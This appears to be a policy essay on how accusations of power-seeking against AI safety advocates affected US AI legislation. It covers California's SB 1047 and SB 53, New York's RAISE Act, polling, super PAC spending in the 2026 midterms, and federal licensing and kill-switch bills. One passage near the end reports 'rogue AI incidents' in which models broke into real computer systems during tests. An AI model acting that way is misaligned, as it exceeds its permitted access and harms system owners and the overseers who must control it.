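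Opponents also had many other arguments. The main objections to SB 1047, according to Kohler and Klaus (2024) in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, were that it rested on alarmist fantasies, would hurt American competitiveness and open models, would hinder safety research, intruded on the federal government's job, and ignored nearer problems such as disinformation. Their list doesn't include the accusation that advocates sought power, though the worry about open models is close to the charge of regulatory capture. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

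Good evidence of damage would be a politician citing the accusation as a reason for voting no, a likely ally leaving because of it, or public support falling after it spread. The rival explanations predict different patterns. Lobbying should weaken laws even where few legislators distrust safety advocates. A new president should matter more in Washington than in the state capitals. Fear of China should make legislators more likely to oppose any rule that slows American companies, whoever proposes it.

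### From licenses to disclosure

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report certain safety incidents to the state. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it adopts key elements of a report by experts Newsom had asked for advice. That report stressed transparency, which may have given Wiener the go-ahead, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

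The new law left out the parts of SB 1047 that gave the state the most leverage over a release: the outside audits, the duty to be able to shut a model down, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The state senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). That was the same 21-vote margin as SB 1047, so legislators evidently hadn't turned against safety bills in the meantime.

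The accusation may have contributed to a change in the bill's sponsors. The California Legislature's analysis lists Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action, and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the SB 1047 sponsor that opponents had attacked most, was not among them. The center may have stayed away to spare the bill those attacks, or it may have had other work.

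At least one prominent opponent of SB 1047 rejected the bill without accepting the accusation about its supporters' motives. Dean Ball, who later worked for Trump, wrote *What Comes After SB 1047?* in Hyperdimensional the day after the veto. He called safety advocates long-term friends of anyone who wants technology to improve the world. He also suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, transparency or whistleblower protection, and expected something sensible to emerge if people put real effort into any of them. SB 53 was close to what he had recommended.

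New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a much weaker one. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a near-stalemate in which she treated her proposal as a best offer, before legislative leaders won back some of what she had cut. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that she signed the bill on December 19, a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. She signed the agreed amendments the following March.

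| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework and transparency reports | Safety protocols |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State office involved | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
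| Permission needed before release | No | No |

Pozza, Scott and White call the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents a marked departure from California's law in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's deadline falls to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* reports that the final fines are much smaller than those in the June 2025 bill, which allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

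Lobbying explains New York's retreat on its AI safety bill better than the accusation does. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul said that New York was setting the national standard for AI regulation, and she is unlikely to have said this if she suspected the bill's supporters of a power grab.

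One amendment does address the charge about capture. The original bill used computing power to decide which companies counted as large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final law uses revenue, and Andrews gives the figure as $500 million. A startup can therefore train an enormous model without taking on the heaviest duties until its revenue reaches that level. But this also exempts a small company with a dangerous model from duties that a big company with a harmless one must meet. The stated purpose of the amendment was to bring the law closer to California's, so the accusation influenced the change at most indirectly.

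### Open-source developers and Republicans

The accusation probably did the most harm among open-source developers. In 2023, Jeremy Howard was on good enough terms with the people who wrote the white paper to review their drafts. A year later, possible harm to open models was one of the main arguments against SB 1047. Richard Ngo wrote in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that reputational damage builds up over time and encourages an "us vs them" attitude, which makes it harder to find the truth. He considered the open-source debate the most notable example.

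Much of this quarrel would have happened without the accusation. People who publish model weights have good reason to oppose a rule against publishing them, even if they trust the people who wrote it. Distrust matters more when the two sides have to settle details, such as how much testing is enough or who sits on a board. The disclosure laws of 2025 left them less to settle, since a developer can publish both a safety framework and its model weights.

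It is harder to argue that the accusation was decisive among Republicans. If it had persuaded them, they should have backed the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which safety advocates opposed. Instead, more than a dozen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the ban, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the effort to strike it from the budget bill after briefly agreeing to a compromise with its main champion, Ted Cruz. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1.

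The senators were less united than that tally suggests. Cruz voted to remove the ban once he had lost. Blackburn was worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate, and the governors wanted to keep control over their own laws. The vote is good evidence that Republicans would defend state AI laws against the technology industry, but most of those laws had nothing to do with human extinction. A senator could vote for the amendment and still distrust the Future of Life Institute.

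More direct cooperation came in September 2026, when Josh Hawley, the Republican who had proposed licensing with Richard Blumenthal in 2023, was again working with him. The two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy, another Republican senator, was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Stanciuc also reports that senators expected none of the AI bills to move soon. Advocates had Republican partners, but not yet enough to pass a bill.

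The people safety advocates lost were fewer but more powerful. Andreessen, Horowitz and David Sacks carried the accusation to the White House, which is the clearest way it could have led to a political defeat for the advocates. But the investors had other reasons for backing Trump, and Trump had his own reason for opposing limits on AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that he resisted slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage.

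### Public opinion

Ortutay and Sanders were writing about a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, conducted between September 24 and 28, 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent called the speed of AI's development "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Slightly less than half said the same of competing with China, which suggests that the China argument influenced officials more than voters.

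A second poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), asked 1,007 likely voters a blunter question in an online survey on September 15 and 16: "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety was the answer for 76 percent and innovation for 12 percent, with a margin of error of 4 points. Among Republicans, 73 percent chose safety and 18 percent innovation. The wording makes safety an easy answer, because respondents give up nothing by choosing it and the word could refer to anything from bioweapons to children's chatbots.

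If the accusation had turned the public against safety rules, the effect should be largest among Republicans, who are the most likely to have heard it from leaders they trust. Yet 54 percent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with 76 percent of Democrats. The 22-point gap leaves room for some effect, but without answers to the same questions from 2022, before most people had heard the accusation, nobody can tell how much of the gap it caused.

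These questions also measure concern about AI, not trust in the people who campaign about it. Someone can want AI under human control and still distrust the Center for AI Safety or Congress. In the AP-NORC survey, 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, a larger share than chose either party. This distrust is awkward for safety advocates because nearly all their proposals depend on the government.

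### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, opponents of strict AI rules launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money if they don't coordinate with candidates. It started with more than $100 million from a16z, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its beliefs included the capture charge that regulation entrenches established companies, as well as the view that regulation helps China, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

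Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June 2026, while Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million for him. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

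After that the network struggled. It reported no new donations for the third quarter, a spokesman said Conway regretted giving, and Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's own staff. It spent some of its remaining money on candidates its founders would once have opposed, including $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

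The accusation did not stop donors from giving large sums to AI safety advocacy. According to Gage, who uses a tracker run by the publication Transformer, pro-safety super PACs spent $44.4 million and the industry's spent $27.9 million. Stan, using a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit.

| Group | Main sources of money | Results in November 2026, as Gage reports them |
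|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic and its staff | Its four Democrats won; four of its five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed in the general election lost |

Hashim's Transformer article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that industry groups had failed while safety groups "won big". Hashim considers only one of Leading the Future's races competitive, the South Carolina Senate race. According to Stan, the network spent $4.8 million there on Darline Graham, a Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

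Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Democrats won both houses by wide margins. All three of Leading the Future's losing candidates were Republicans, and so were all four of Public First's, even though the two networks wanted opposite things. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance helped to defeat, is one of the few exceptions. Cryptocurrency groups had similar results. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the largest of them lost three of its four competitive general-election races, although nobody had accused its opponents of wanting a world government.

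Hashim doubted that AI had decided many votes outside local races. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but the question grouped concerns about electricity costs with concerns about the end of the world. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns for tougher rules for technology companies, counted 136 races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about such companies or AI, compared with two advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Most of the new advertisements were about the cost of living or corruption in Washington.

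The election did change the risk for politicians. Legislators had reason to fear a group with $100 million, and Hashim expects them to fear it less after watching it lose. Wiener, who had written both of California's bills and was attacked over them more than anyone, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. The victory has a drawback for safety advocates, because Anthropic paid for much of it. Anyone who believes that the company wants rules in order to hold back its competitors can now cite its $40 million as evidence.

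### The return of approval before release

The accusation did not discredit licensing for good, since politicians still proposed it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one of them, the MONITOR Act by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, as a full licensing regime under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and says the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing.

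The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes further in most respects. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Officials could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, and so could forbid fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would start after 18 months. The draft has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

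Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its history shows how far the argument had moved. In June, Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally signed on to, leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two.

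The White House had also shifted. Its Super Intelligence Force, which first met in October, told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Annual outside audits were among the requirements a16z had fought in SB 1047.

Hashim and Irwin attribute much of the change in mood to the rogue AI incidents of the preceding months, in which models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests. That explanation fits events better than a change in safety advocates' reputation does. By the autumn of 2026 the advocates could point to real, if much smaller, examples of what they feared. Trump's own controls on Anthropic had also made it harder for Republicans to call requiring approval before a model's release a left-wing scheme.

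None of the bills is law. Hashim, who wants strong rules, expects one to pass early in 2027, but it would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

Safety advocates also criticized Anthropic, which their opponents usually treat as their ally. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

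The draft does not fit well with Sacks's theory that Anthropic wanted harsh rules to crush startups, since a company trying to do that would have asked for licenses. It looks more like regulatory capture as Wei and colleagues more broadly define it, which includes weakening a law. The advocates' anger is also evidence that they and Anthropic were not running a single campaign, even if Anthropic funded some of their election victories.

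### Could advocates have avoided the hostility?

Ngo and Ben Landau-Taylor both thought safety advocates had caused much of their own trouble. Some of the advocates' choices do look like mistakes, such as the white paper's thin treatment of centralized power and the private promotion of licensing in Congress. Kohler and Klaus think SB 1047 attracted so much criticism partly because its first version exposed developers to perjury charges and used unfamiliar legal language that could have had far-reaching effects on open models. By the time Wiener amended the bill, it had already had a bad reputation for half a year.

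A reader later reviewed Ngo's essay and gave it a score of zero because he thought it overlooked how American politics works. In his view, Americans' party loyalties now line up with so many other parts of their identity that any prominent issue will divide them by party, and better manners from safety advocates would have made little difference. He thought only a different voting system, such as proportional representation, would change this. On this view, advocates need public attention to get laws passed, but that attention makes the issue partisan.

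The timing counts against part of this theory, because Andreessen, Howard and Chau attacked safety advocates in 2023, when few voters cared about AI. Mass polarization therefore can't explain the hostility of the people who started the fight. They were reacting to specific proposals that threatened their work, investments or principles. When the public began to pay attention, most Republicans shared the advocates' worry about the speed of AI development.

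But the reviewer may be right about politicians. Democrats made AI companies a campaign issue in 2026, and most of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost, which gives the next Republican candidate little reason to take its help. Ball saw this possibility in 2024. After the veto, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host close to effective altruism, asked whether people worried about extinction should join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing one enormous AI bill. Ball said this "could even work", but he feared that AI safety would become "just another generic left-wing cause".

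Two years later, teachers' unions were helping to fund Guardrails Alliance. This worked, at least in a Democratic year, but whether it was wise depends on how long Democrats stay in power and whether a law needs to remain in force after they lose it.

Ngo himself didn't think advocates should always avoid hostility. He wrote that people easily overrate the effect of bad publicity, and that trying to escape it often does more harm than the publicity itself. If advocates had dropped every proposal that critics called authoritarian, they would have had nothing to offer Congress in the autumn of 2026, when legislators suddenly wanted detailed plans.

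The criticism also did some good. The laws that passed in California and New York protect small companies better than a rule based on computing power alone would have, and SB 53 protects employees who report dangers inside the companies. The criticism may also have encouraged Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups. Even some campaigners for regulation have come to share the critics' concern about who controls AI. Gage describes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together as believing that this is the problem, rather than the technology itself. The critics can't take credit for CalCompute, the most direct attempt in either state to share computing power more widely, because it was in SB 1047 before a16z wrote its letter against the bill.
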